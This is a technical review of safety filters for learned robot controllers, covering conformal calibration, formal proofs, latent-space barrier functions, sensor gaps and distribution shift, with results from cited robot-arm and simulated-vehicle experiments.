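Conformal prediction derives a bound from the ranks of past results. Suppose an engineer simulates 999 runs and records the smallest margin in each. The runs are *exchangeable* with the next one if all 1,000 could have occurred in any order with equal probability. The next run is then no more likely than any other to be the worst, so the chance that its margin is smaller than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. The smallest recorded margin is therefore a lower bound for the next run with α = 0.001, whatever the distribution of margins.

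The conformal guarantee from 999 samples differs from the guarantee from 13,809 samples. It holds on average over all the batches of 999 that the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky batch gives a bound that is too optimistic. Lin and Bansal show that if the engineer wants confidence in the particular batch, conformal prediction leads to exactly the same formula as scenario optimisation.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Successive moments of one flight usually aren't, and neither are tests on dry roads followed by use on wet ones. (Adaptive conformal methods adjust the bound during use to cope with such changes.)

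A conformal guarantee can also hold for a group without holding for each member. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, train networks to predict from camera images the chance that a simulated racing car will be on the track some steps later. They divide validation data into groups and use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the average predicted chance and the actual fraction of safe cases in a group. This guarantee is relative to the grouped data. In a group that is 90% safe, every car could have a 10% chance of leaving the track, or one car in ten could be certain to leave it, and a filter must distinguish between these cases.

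### Proofs about every state

Ruling out a narrow band of bad states requires a proof that covers every state. A simulation can cover more than one state if nearby trajectories stay close together. Suppose the distance between any two trajectories under the same actions grows by at most 1% per step. Two trajectories that start a distance r apart are then at most about 2.7r apart after 100 steps. If a simulated run stays at least that far from failure and ends at least that far inside the refuge, every state within r of its starting point is also safe. If the distance could grow by 10% per step, the factor would be about 14,000, and the run would certify only states very close to its starting point.

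Li and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in this way and also allow for bounded disturbances. They propose a second method based on cone programming, an efficient form of optimisation. Both give certainty instead of a probability, provided that the model and the disturbance bound are right. Either can run during operation to certify the states around the current one. Li and colleagues tested their approach on a small racing drone that had to overtake another, a problem with 12 state variables.

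For a learned barrier function h, formal network verification must prove that h is negative throughout the failure set and that every state with h ≥ 0 has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. A verifier computes bounds on the network's output over a small box of states, layer by layer. If the bounds are tight enough, the proof covers every state in the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again. This can expose a faulty band that random tests miss, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

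A third approach bounds the error in V. Suppose someone proves that a network violates a discounted equation by at most η in every state. One exact update then changes the network's function by at most η, and brings it closer to the true solution by a factor of γ. If E is the largest error, then E ≤ η + γE, so

E ≤ η / (1 − γ).

With η = 0.01, the error is at most 1 for γ = 0.99 and at most 10 for γ = 0.999, so raising γ to reduce the bias of discounting weakens the guarantee. With Li and colleagues' equation, the error bound proves that any state with a learned value above η/(1 − γ) can reach the refuge safely. The bound doesn't prove safety with Fisac and colleagues' equation, because even the exact solution can label a doomed state as safe.

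Certified Approximate Reachability, or CARe (2025), takes a similar approach to the differential equation. A logic solver tries to prove that the network violates the equation by less than a set tolerance everywhere. If it finds a state with a larger violation, training continues with that state included. El-Hajj and colleagues suggest that such certificates may extend to their own equation. But over an unlimited horizon, a uniform error bound would be of little use for that equation, because safe states have a value of exactly zero and any margin of error would include negative values.

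These proofs are stronger than sampling and are preferable for a small system or a small part of a large one. For a network with many inputs, sampling is usually the only check that finishes.

### Controllers that see through a camera

A verifier can't bound a controller's behaviour over all possible images, since most of them look like noise and no camera would take them. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to describe the images that matter. The generator produces an image from the true state and a short list of numbers z, usually ten, that represents everything else in the scene, such as lighting and road texture.

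The dynamics f are known. From a given starting state, a verifier bounds the actions that the controller could take for every possible z. The dynamics turn these actions into a set of possible next states, and the process repeats for K steps. If no set touches the failure set, the starting state is safe for K steps under every appearance the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues do this for 2,000 random starting states. If a fraction s of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the safe fraction of all starting states is at least

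s − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 3%, so the guarantee would be only about 97% even if every state passed. Lin and Bansal's formula would give about 99.85% from the same data, so the weak figure comes from the formula, not the controller.

The guarantee holds in the worst case over appearances, but only with some probability over starting states. It assumes that, for every state and scene, there is some z from which the generator produces an image within a fixed distance of the real one. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the best z for each image in a test set. The average error was small, but the assumption is about the largest error. If the generator hasn't learned to produce glare, for example, the proof doesn't cover scenes with glare.

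Ma and colleagues also use the verifier's bounds during training, starting with short horizons and giving extra practice on states that are hard to verify. In simulated aircraft taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a miniature physical car, their controllers had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those from three earlier methods. The greyscale images were 8 × 16 pixels for the driving and taxiing tasks and 64 × 64 for the drone. These results show that proofs about vision are possible for a narrow task, but with images far less detailed than those a modern robot uses.

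### Why learned values make poor barrier functions

A switching filter needs only the sign of V, but a barrier filter also has to know how much of the remaining margin each action would use up. In discrete time, with κ between 0 and 1, the barrier condition is

h(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x).

In theory, V can serve as h, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found two reasons why learned versions work badly when the state is a latent state from a world model. (Safety in the latent space also has to carry over to the real system, which is a separate problem.)

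The first is the margin l. People can easily label an image as a failure or not, but they can't say how close a bag of sweets is to spilling. Designers therefore train a classifier on yes-or-no labels and use its output as l. A good classifier gives nearly the same high value to every safe state, and its output drops abruptly at the edge of failure. The learned V has the same shape, so almost all actions look equally safe until it is too late for a gentle correction.

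Nakamura and colleagues prove that the steepness of V is at most a constant times the steepness of l, if the dynamics don't pull nearby states apart too quickly for the chosen γ. Under that condition, a smooth l is sufficient for a smooth V. They also conclude that a smooth l is necessary, which the theorem doesn't show but their experiments support.

The second is the training data. Reinforcement learning mostly samples the actions of the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The barrier filter has to evaluate the actions of the task policy, which does grasp it, and the training data contain few of these.

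LatentCBF changes the training in two ways. It adds a penalty on the slope of l, taken from work on image generators, so that l falls gradually between safe and failed examples without more labels. It then trains V on data drawn half from the safety policy and half from a task policy.

On a simulated car with a camera, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. The barrier filter's corrections were 13% smaller than those of a switching filter with the same value function when both were trained without the penalty, and 45% smaller with it. Part of that increase came from the switching filter, whose corrections grew larger with the penalty. The barrier filter's average correction fell from 1.3 to 1.1.

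The difference was clearer on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. Each method had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version trained without the task policy's data spilled the bag in 20% of trials.

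All three filters prevented every spill, so better training helped only with completing the task. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, because the latent state, the dynamics and V are all learned. If the 60 trials were independent, zero spills would give a 95% confidence upper bound of just under 5% on the spill rate, but only for this task policy, this bag and these three starting positions.

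## When does a safe set computed in a learned latent space hold in the real system?

A proof that a latent state can never leave a certain set applies only to the world model. For the guarantee to hold in the real system, the latent dynamics must stay close to the real dynamics, and no latent state that counts as safe can represent a real state that has already failed.

### The latent safe set

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) state these requirements mathematically in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Their encoder E maps the real state x to a latent state z = E(x), and the controller computes its action a from z alone. The latent dynamics f_z then predict the next z.

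The *latent safe set* contains the latent states that no state in the failure set maps to. If a crashed car and an undamaged one map to the same latent state z, then z is outside the latent safe set, because the controller can't distinguish them. The name is slightly misleading, since a latent state in this set can still represent a car that is bound to crash a second later. Ruling this out requires a barrier function h whose non-negative region lies inside the latent safe set.

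The *conjugacy error* ε measures how well the latent dynamics match the real ones. Take a real state, let the real system move one step, and encode the result. Then start again from the same state, encode it first, and let the latent dynamics predict the step. The conjugacy error is the largest distance between the two answers over all the states in a given region:

ε = max over x of | E(f(x, a)) − f_z(E(x), a) |.

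The braking car's real state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. If the encoder keeps only d, the latent safe set is correct, but ε is large. Consider two cars at the same distance, one moving at 20 m/s and one parked. In one second of full braking, the first travels 17.5 m and the second doesn't move, so any single prediction of the next distance is wrong by at least 8.75 m for one of them.

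A latent space can have a perfect dynamics model and still be useless for safety. Suppose the encoder keeps only the car's speed. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 m/s each second wherever the wall is, so the latent dynamics can be perfect and ε can be zero. But the latent safe set is empty, because a car at any speed could already be past the wall.

### Carrying the barrier proof over

Applied in the latent space, the discrete-time barrier condition is h(f_z(z, a)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(z). Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. The proof has three steps:

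1. By the barrier condition, h at the predicted next latent state is at least (1 − κ) h(z).
2. The real system's next latent state is at most ε away from the prediction, so h there is at least (1 − κ) h(z) − Lε.
3. If h(z) ≥ −Lε/κ, this is at least −(1 − κ)Lε/κ − Lε, which equals −Lε/κ.

A system that starts in the set where h ≥ −Lε/κ therefore never leaves it. If this set lies inside the latent safe set, the real system never fails.

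With L = 2, ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the slack Lε/κ is 1. A system that starts at h = 0 could fall to −0.1 after one step, −0.19 after two and −0.271 after three. At each step, the model's error can lower h by up to 0.1, while the barrier condition raises it by a tenth of its distance below zero. These two effects balance at h = −1. The designer must therefore choose h so that even latent states with h = −1 are in the latent safe set.

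Raising κ to 0.5 would cut the slack to 0.2. But when h is negative, a larger κ requires the system to return to the set faster, and its actuators may be too weak to do this, as with the braking car at 30 m from the wall.

Establishing ε for a trained model is hard because ε is the worst error over a whole region, while training minimises an average. If the error is 0.05 almost everywhere but reaches 1 in a rarely visited corner, the average barely changes but the slack rises to 20. The check must also cover the real states, not just the latent ones, so compressing the state doesn't remove the difficulty of searching a high-dimensional space.

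The theorem also assumes that the encoder reads the full real state. A robot's encoder usually reads camera images, which may omit part of the state. Lutkus and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Tests on a cart-pole and two vehicles

Lutkus and colleagues tested a closely related stability theorem on a simulated cart that balances a pole. This theorem replaces the barrier function with a *Lyapunov function* W, which is zero at rest and positive elsewhere and must shrink by a fixed fraction at every step. A network compressed the four state variables (the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity) to two.

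They estimated L as 25.6 and ε as 0.0183, and W shrank by at least 15% per step in the latent model. The slack is therefore about 25.6 × 0.0183 / 0.15, or 3.13 with unrounded inputs. If these estimates are right, a system that starts with W at or below 6.71 keeps it there and approaches the region where W is at most 3.13. Computing the effect of the model's error on W directly, without using L and ε, gave 1.93, so the theorem's bound is not very loose. In simulation, W fell below both values and the system came to rest.

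Lutkus and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions on a grid of points, within a region they had only approximated. They say this doesn't rigorously verify stability, and that the example shows how to apply the theorem once someone has verified its conditions.

The researchers tested the barrier theorem in a simulation where a controlled vehicle had to stay at least 4.5 units from another vehicle. The encoder reduces the six state variables, the position and heading of each vehicle, to three, the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second pushed the vehicles together. With L = 1 and κ = 2 per second, the slack is 0.5, so the researchers set the barrier at 5 units. The controlled vehicle reached its goal and kept the required distance.

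The proof works as intended in this example, but the researchers designed the encoder by hand to preserve the distance between the vehicles, and they chose the size of the disturbance themselves. Neither test provides a verified safety guarantee for a learned latent space.

### A perfect model that misses the danger

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety information an encoder loses. Consider all the reachable states that share one latent state z, and pick one of them as a reference. The *fibre defect* D is the most by which the true margin l can fall from the reference state to another state with the same z, taking the worst case over all z. If h(z) is never higher than the margin of the reference state, and the system starts with h at or above −Lε/κ, then at all times

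l(x) ≥ −(Lε/κ + D).

The designer has to add both terms to the safety margin. If an encoder encodes the distance to a wall so imprecisely that l can be up to 3 m below its reference value, the car must stay 3 m further away, on top of the allowance for the model's error.

Mootz and colleagues' main example is a cart-pole whose encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, these two numbers and the force on the cart determine how the pole moves, so the latent model is exact and ε is zero. They simulated two runs with the pole starting at the same angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the middle of a 4 m track, and in the other it started 1.5 m from the middle, moving at 0.5 m/s. The carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively. Because the latent states and actions were identical in both runs, an alarm that used only these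 could not have distinguished the runs.

Some omissions only require a larger safety margin. If the encoder leaves out the sway of a hanging load, but the sway always stays within 10 cm, an extra 10 cm of clearance is enough. The serious omissions are quantities that affect safety and can grow without limit. Mootz and colleagues prove that, for linear systems under some technical conditions, a latent guarantee with a finite margin is possible exactly when the encoder omits no such quantity.

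They also trained 60 encoders that compress the cart-pole's four state variables to two. Half had the additional training goal of making the cart's position recoverable from z by a linear formula. These encoders had a higher average conjugacy error, at 1.29 compared with 0.96. But their median fibre defect was only 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the others, on a scale where the margin is 1 at the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. After subtracting the estimated slack and defect, some safe region remained for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra goal, and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

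These are estimates from samples, and the encoders read the true state instead of images, so the numbers don't prove safety. They do show that an engineer who compares encoders by prediction error alone could pick the wrong one.

### A safety filter learned from images

The *latent safety filter* of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, gives up the proof in order to prevent failures that nobody can write down as a formula, such as spilling a bag of sweets. It works as follows:

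1. Record a robot's observations and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them.
2. Label each recorded observation as failed or not, and train a classifier whose output l(z) is negative for failures. This output serves as the margin.
3. Learn V(z) and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues. Each simulated run starts from a real observation and lasts only a few steps (at most 25 in the first experiment), because longer predictions drift away from the training data.
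4. In use, encode the current observation, predict the next latent state for the proposed action, and switch to the fallback policy unless V there is above a small positive threshold.

Some world models predict a random next state, and the filter averages V over the possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of leading to V = 1 and a 10% chance of leading to V = −1 scores 0.8 and passes. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several random predictions, which would produce a set closer to a robust safe set.

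The latent filter was compared with an exact solution for a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and must steer around a circular obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so the true safe set can be computed on a grid. The latent filter received a camera image and the car's heading, and compressed them to 544 numbers. A second filter used the same learning method but received the true state and the true margin.

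| Filter | Doomed states rated safe (share of all states) | Safe states rated doomed (share of all states) | Safe starts where the fallback avoided a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 246 of 250 |
| Latent state | 0.3% | 2.1% | 240 of 250 |

The true-state filter scored 0.987 on F1, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, and the latent-state filter scored 0.984. The latent filter was more cautious, although its fallback policy crashed from ten states where a crash was avoidable. This was a favourable test because the speed never changed and the image and heading together revealed the whole state.

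When the researchers trained the world model on data without any right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious. A gap could also make the filter too permissive, since it can only prevent failures that the world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

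The next task, which had no exact solution, was for a simulated robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. One recorded failure shows that the filter had learned to do more than recognise failures. V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fall at step 28, when they were down.

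Over 50 trials, the arm knocked over a red block in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. It lifted the green block in all the other runs. An alternative method, which estimates the probability of failure, had a failure rate of 22% at its stricter setting, but the arm then did not finish the task in 70% of runs.

The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a control policy they had deliberately trained badly. The policy had learned to lift a bag of Skittles by the wrong end, from demonstrations in which the bag was sealed. When the bag was open, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs it spilled only one sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with good control.

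These reductions are useful, but the robot still spills in a quarter of its runs, so it has no safety guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say the method lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Even a perfectly trained V would guarantee only that the robot avoids failure as well as it can in its own representation of the world.

The barrier theorem can't fill this gap on its own because it requires a valid barrier function and a bound on ε, and the filter has neither. Nakamura and colleagues also found, in their later work on LatentCBF, that a learned V is often very steep near the edge of failure. A steep function has a large L, so even a small model error produces a large slack.

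### Danger that the camera can't see

Belief sets cover only the hidden variables a designer has listed, and a learned latent state has no such list. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies what happens when the latent state omits a variable that matters for safety.

In the first experiment, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C, which it could do by lifting the pan. One latent safety filter used only a colour camera, and another also used an infrared camera, which measures heat. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

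The camera-only filter often intervened while the wax was still below the limit, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate, probably because its world model had not learned what lifting the pan does. In one recorded run, the arm lifted the pan, but the model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. If every action appears to lead to failure, the fallback policy cannot use V to identify the right one.

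In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats, but the camera image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it continued to heat up but avoided every image that the classifier would label as a failure. When the filter also received infrared images, it drove the vehicle off in time.

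Kim and colleagues call this problem an *estimation gap*: the observations don't reveal whether the system is failing now. To detect one, they estimate how much an observation tells us about the safety label. Let Y be the label, safe or unsafe, and let X be the observation. If H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, the score is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

The score is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines whether the system is safe. The score's numerator is the *mutual information*. Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use its errors to estimate a lower bound on the score.

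For the wax, the mutual-information score was 0.221 for the colour camera and 0.801 for infrared. The accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, but accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare. If 90% of moments are safe, a classifier that has learned nothing can be right 90% of the time by always answering "safe". Because the mutual-information score is only a lower bound, a low score could mean that the classifier was too simple to find information that was there. A low score is therefore best treated as a warning, followed by a test of another sensor.

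### Failures that the camera sees too late

In the second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling any. Camera images show a spill once it happens, so the camera's mutual-information score was 0.962. But the images don't show whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*, where the observations reveal a failure when it occurs but don't allow the robot to predict it reliably.

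For this task, the researchers used a simpler filter that doesn't learn V. The world model simulates each action chunk (the next 16 time steps of proposed actions), and the filter blocks the chunk if the predicted probability of a spill exceeds a threshold at any point. To test the predictions, they first let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times with the filter off. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also used data from a touch sensor in the robot's finger did so for only one.

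The camera-only model couldn't tell whether the bottle was empty, but these predictions were also overconfident. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, so a model with no other information about its contents should have put the chance of a spill from a full pouring motion at around one half.

This gap was also hard to see in overall accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared 16-step predictions on held-out data, the F1 score was 0.988 for the camera-only model and 0.991 with touch. But on the cases where the two models disagreed, the camera-only model scored 0 and the model with touch scored 0.738. Most moments in the data are easy to classify, so the overall score depends little on the few that decide whether the rice spills.

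### Two remedies that cost caution

The simplest remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both on a walking robot, and the filter that used both had the lowest collision rate. But an extra sensor may be too expensive or fragile to put on every robot.

Kim and colleagues therefore tried using infrared only in training. The world model has to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images, but the encoder still receives only colour images, so the robot needs only the colour camera at deployment. The table compares the three filters on the wax task, with temperatures converted from the infrared camera's pixel intensities.

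| World model | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Temperature when the filter intervened (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 69 ± 6°C |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5°C |
| Colour only, with infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4°C |

The fallback policy learned to lift the pan during the extra training, but the filter still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature because the colour image doesn't contain that information, and the mutual-information score stayed low at 0.15. As a result, the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with a working infrared camera.

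The evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers recorded 20 successes in 20 trials, but their 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 80%. They also saved several versions of each policy during training and reported the best one, so a typical training run might do worse.

To compensate for prediction gaps, they calibrated the filter's threshold with conformal prediction. For each of the 50 pours that spilled, they recorded the highest spill probability each model had predicted for the action chunk responsible. They then set the threshold so that the filter should let through at most about 12% of future spills (α = 0.12), provided that future spills are exchangeable with the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, because it had rated so many real spills as unlikely.

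In new trials, both filters let the robot spill in 7 of 50 runs with a full bottle, or 14%, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera-only filter therefore treated full and empty bottles almost alike. It met its target by blocking most pours, because calibration can make a filter more cautious but can't supply missing information about which bottle is full.

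A calibrated threshold also protects only against errors in the calibrated quantity. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user define a failure during operation by supplying an image of it. They use conformal prediction to decide how similar a latent state must be to the image to count as a failure, then apply the same threshold to V. The guarantee covers the similarity measure but not V, and they assume the errors in V are small. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating predicted spill probabilities against real spills, so their threshold accounts for the world model's errors.

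### When the encoder discards what the camera saw

A latent state can also omit a variable that is clearly visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball that moves through a maze with a block somewhere in its path. The encoder receives camera images that show the block, along with the ball's position and velocity. It is trained to produce latent states from which the next latent state is easy to predict, and it can do this without retaining information about the block.

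The researchers tested whether the world model had kept the block in its latent state by building 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position. In each pair, the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter on the latent state did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair.

They then compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of a finished world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only safety labels. They used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

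| Use of safety labels | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangers due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels in world-model training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the classifier on the finished world model accepted as safe 15% of the dangers that the block caused. Its average error stayed near 2% because it caught nearly all the collisions with walls, which it could predict from the ball's position and velocity. An average guarantee can therefore hide a high miss rate for one kind of danger. An engineer who needs the guarantee to hold for blocks should calibrate on dangers that involve blocks.

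Mootz and colleagues also measure how well a latent space separates safe cases from dangerous ones. They divide the latent states and actions into cells of similar cases, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of safe cases to block every recorded dangerous one. The overlap was about 96% for the world model's latent state and 45% for the separate encoder's. A real filter can distinguish between cases within a cell, so these numbers are useful for comparing encoders but don't predict refusal rates.

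For this task, a separate encoder was clearly the best choice. With it, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a wall collision fell from 37% to 6%. With the other two filters, the share was 1% or less, partly because they so often stopped the ball from going anywhere. Tabbara and colleagues' filter also has its own encoder. But a separate encoder can only recover what the image contains, so it would not have helped with the wax.

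The comparison covers one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, whereas the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal. The 2% bound therefore doesn't formally apply to the planner, and they leave that extension to future work.

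## What fails when deployment differs from training?

A filter calibrated on random actions may perform worse once a planner picks the actions. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a model or bound and the data the system encounters in deployment. Distribution shift can invalidate several parts of the safety proof, and a remedy for one kind of shift may not help with another.

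### Four kinds of shift

The *dynamics* can change. For example, the braking car may use a safe set computed for a dry road when the road is wet. The proof assumed that f was right, or that its error stayed within a stated bound.

The *observations* can change while the dynamics stay the same. If the camera's images arrive half a second late, a wall that the car is approaching at 20 m/s appears 10 m further away than it is. The filter then starts braking 30 m from the wall instead of 40 m, and the car crashes. This happens even with a perfect model of the brakes, because the controller is using the wrong state. A dirty lens can cause a similar failure if it makes the encoder produce the wrong latent state.

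*New hazards* can appear that the failure set doesn't include, such as a child in front of the wall. They also undermine calibration. Mootz and colleagues prove their bound on accepted dangers only for dangers exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so a filter calibrated on walls and blocks has no guarantee for a staircase.

The filter itself can cause a shift, even if nothing else changes. Suppose an engineer records a car's planner running without a filter, then uses those runs to calibrate the filter. In use, the filter stops the car or turns it aside, which puts it in states that the recorded runs never reached. The calibration assumed that new runs would be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the filter's interventions break that assumption.

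If an engineer expects a shift and can bound it, they can use the bound to compute a robust safe set. For other shifts, the robot needs a warning sign while it operates. Researchers have tried using disagreement between networks, unexpected behavior in the learned V, and errors in the world model's predictions.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can make large prediction errors where it has no training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid a region it never enters in the training data. When the model simulates the car driving into this region, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate driving into the region as safe. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust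 Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the fallback policy can learn to exploit these errors, because training rewards it for finding high values.

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures:

1. Train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network predicts a mean and a spread.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree, and call this u.
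3. Use held-out runs to choose a threshold u_max.
4. Add u to the latent state, and replace the margin with min{ l(z), c(u_max − u) }, where c is a positive constant.
5. Learn V and the fallback policy from the new margin.

The disagreement u is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution, however wide, and large when each confidently predicts a different outcome. The filter can therefore allow ordinary randomness while avoiding situations the networks haven't learned.

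Because the margin includes u, unfamiliar states count as unsafe in V, and the filter can turn the robot back before it reaches them. Dyna-SAuR's certain region works in much the same way.

Seo and colleagues used 500 held-out runs to set the threshold for the simulated car. For each run, they found the level that 95% of its disagreement values stayed below. They then chose a threshold that 95% of these levels stayed below. For a new run from the same distribution, there is a 95% probability that at most 5% of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because engineers have no examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate on.

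The choice of threshold strongly affects how often the learned V misclassifies states. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 runs that never entered the failure set, then compared V with an exact solution. With the calibrated threshold, V misclassified 5% of doomed states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced that error to 3%, but increased the share of safe states misclassified as doomed from 7% to 15%.

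In another test, the training data included 1,000 expert runs that stayed safe and 50 random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. An ordinary latent safety filter misclassified 30% of the states where a crash was already unavoidable as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, the fallback policy avoided a crash 63% of the time with the ordinary filter and 82% with UNISafe. When the data included 1,000 random runs, both filters were equally accurate, so UNISafe helps most when data about danger are scarce.

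Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They tested two planners, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitated 200 safe runs.

| Planner | Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
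| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Imitation | Ordinary latent filter | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 15% | 57% | 28% |

The ordinary filter made the imitating planner less safe. UNISafe cut the planner's failures by two thirds, but more than a quarter of the runs with UNISafe never finished.

In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe can also halt and request human help if even the fallback action exceeds the disagreement threshold. It kept running when the target block was a different colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

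These are large improvements, though Seo and colleagues don't claim to guarantee no failures. They assume the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. They also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even where the networks agree.

### Wrong predictions that look familiar

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement tracks a world model's real errors. Their four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task, they trained recurrent state-space models with five random seeds and added a decoder that turns latent states back into body positions.

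For each task and seed, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the least disagreement (familiar) and the ten with the most (unfamiliar). From each start, the world model predicted 50 steps ahead ten times, without seeing any new images. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions. This gave 500 comparisons at each time step for each group.

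From familiar starts, the error grew over the 50 steps while the disagreement stayed low. When the start was unfamiliar, the disagreement began high but quickly fell to the familiar level, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues present these results as curves and give no single number for the size of the error. The pattern appeared in models with a continuous random component and in those with a discrete one.

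They attribute this to latent states drifting towards regions that are well represented in the training data, which they call *attractor* behaviour. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of steps of a cheetah running and almost none of it lying on its back. If it starts from the cheetah on its back, it may soon predict a running cheetah. All the networks were trained on plenty of running, so their predictions then agree, even though the real cheetah is still on its back.

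The direct evidence for attractors comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, an analysis Berger and colleagues call qualitative. For comparison, they plotted a model that uses body positions instead of images. When this model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to notice. They suspect the cause is how latent world models learn, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem.

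The models also overestimated rewards when they predicted without images, probably because the agent performed well in the familiar regions. Berger and colleagues didn't test safety margins, but if a robot's training data are mostly safe, predictions that drift towards familiar regions could also make V too high.

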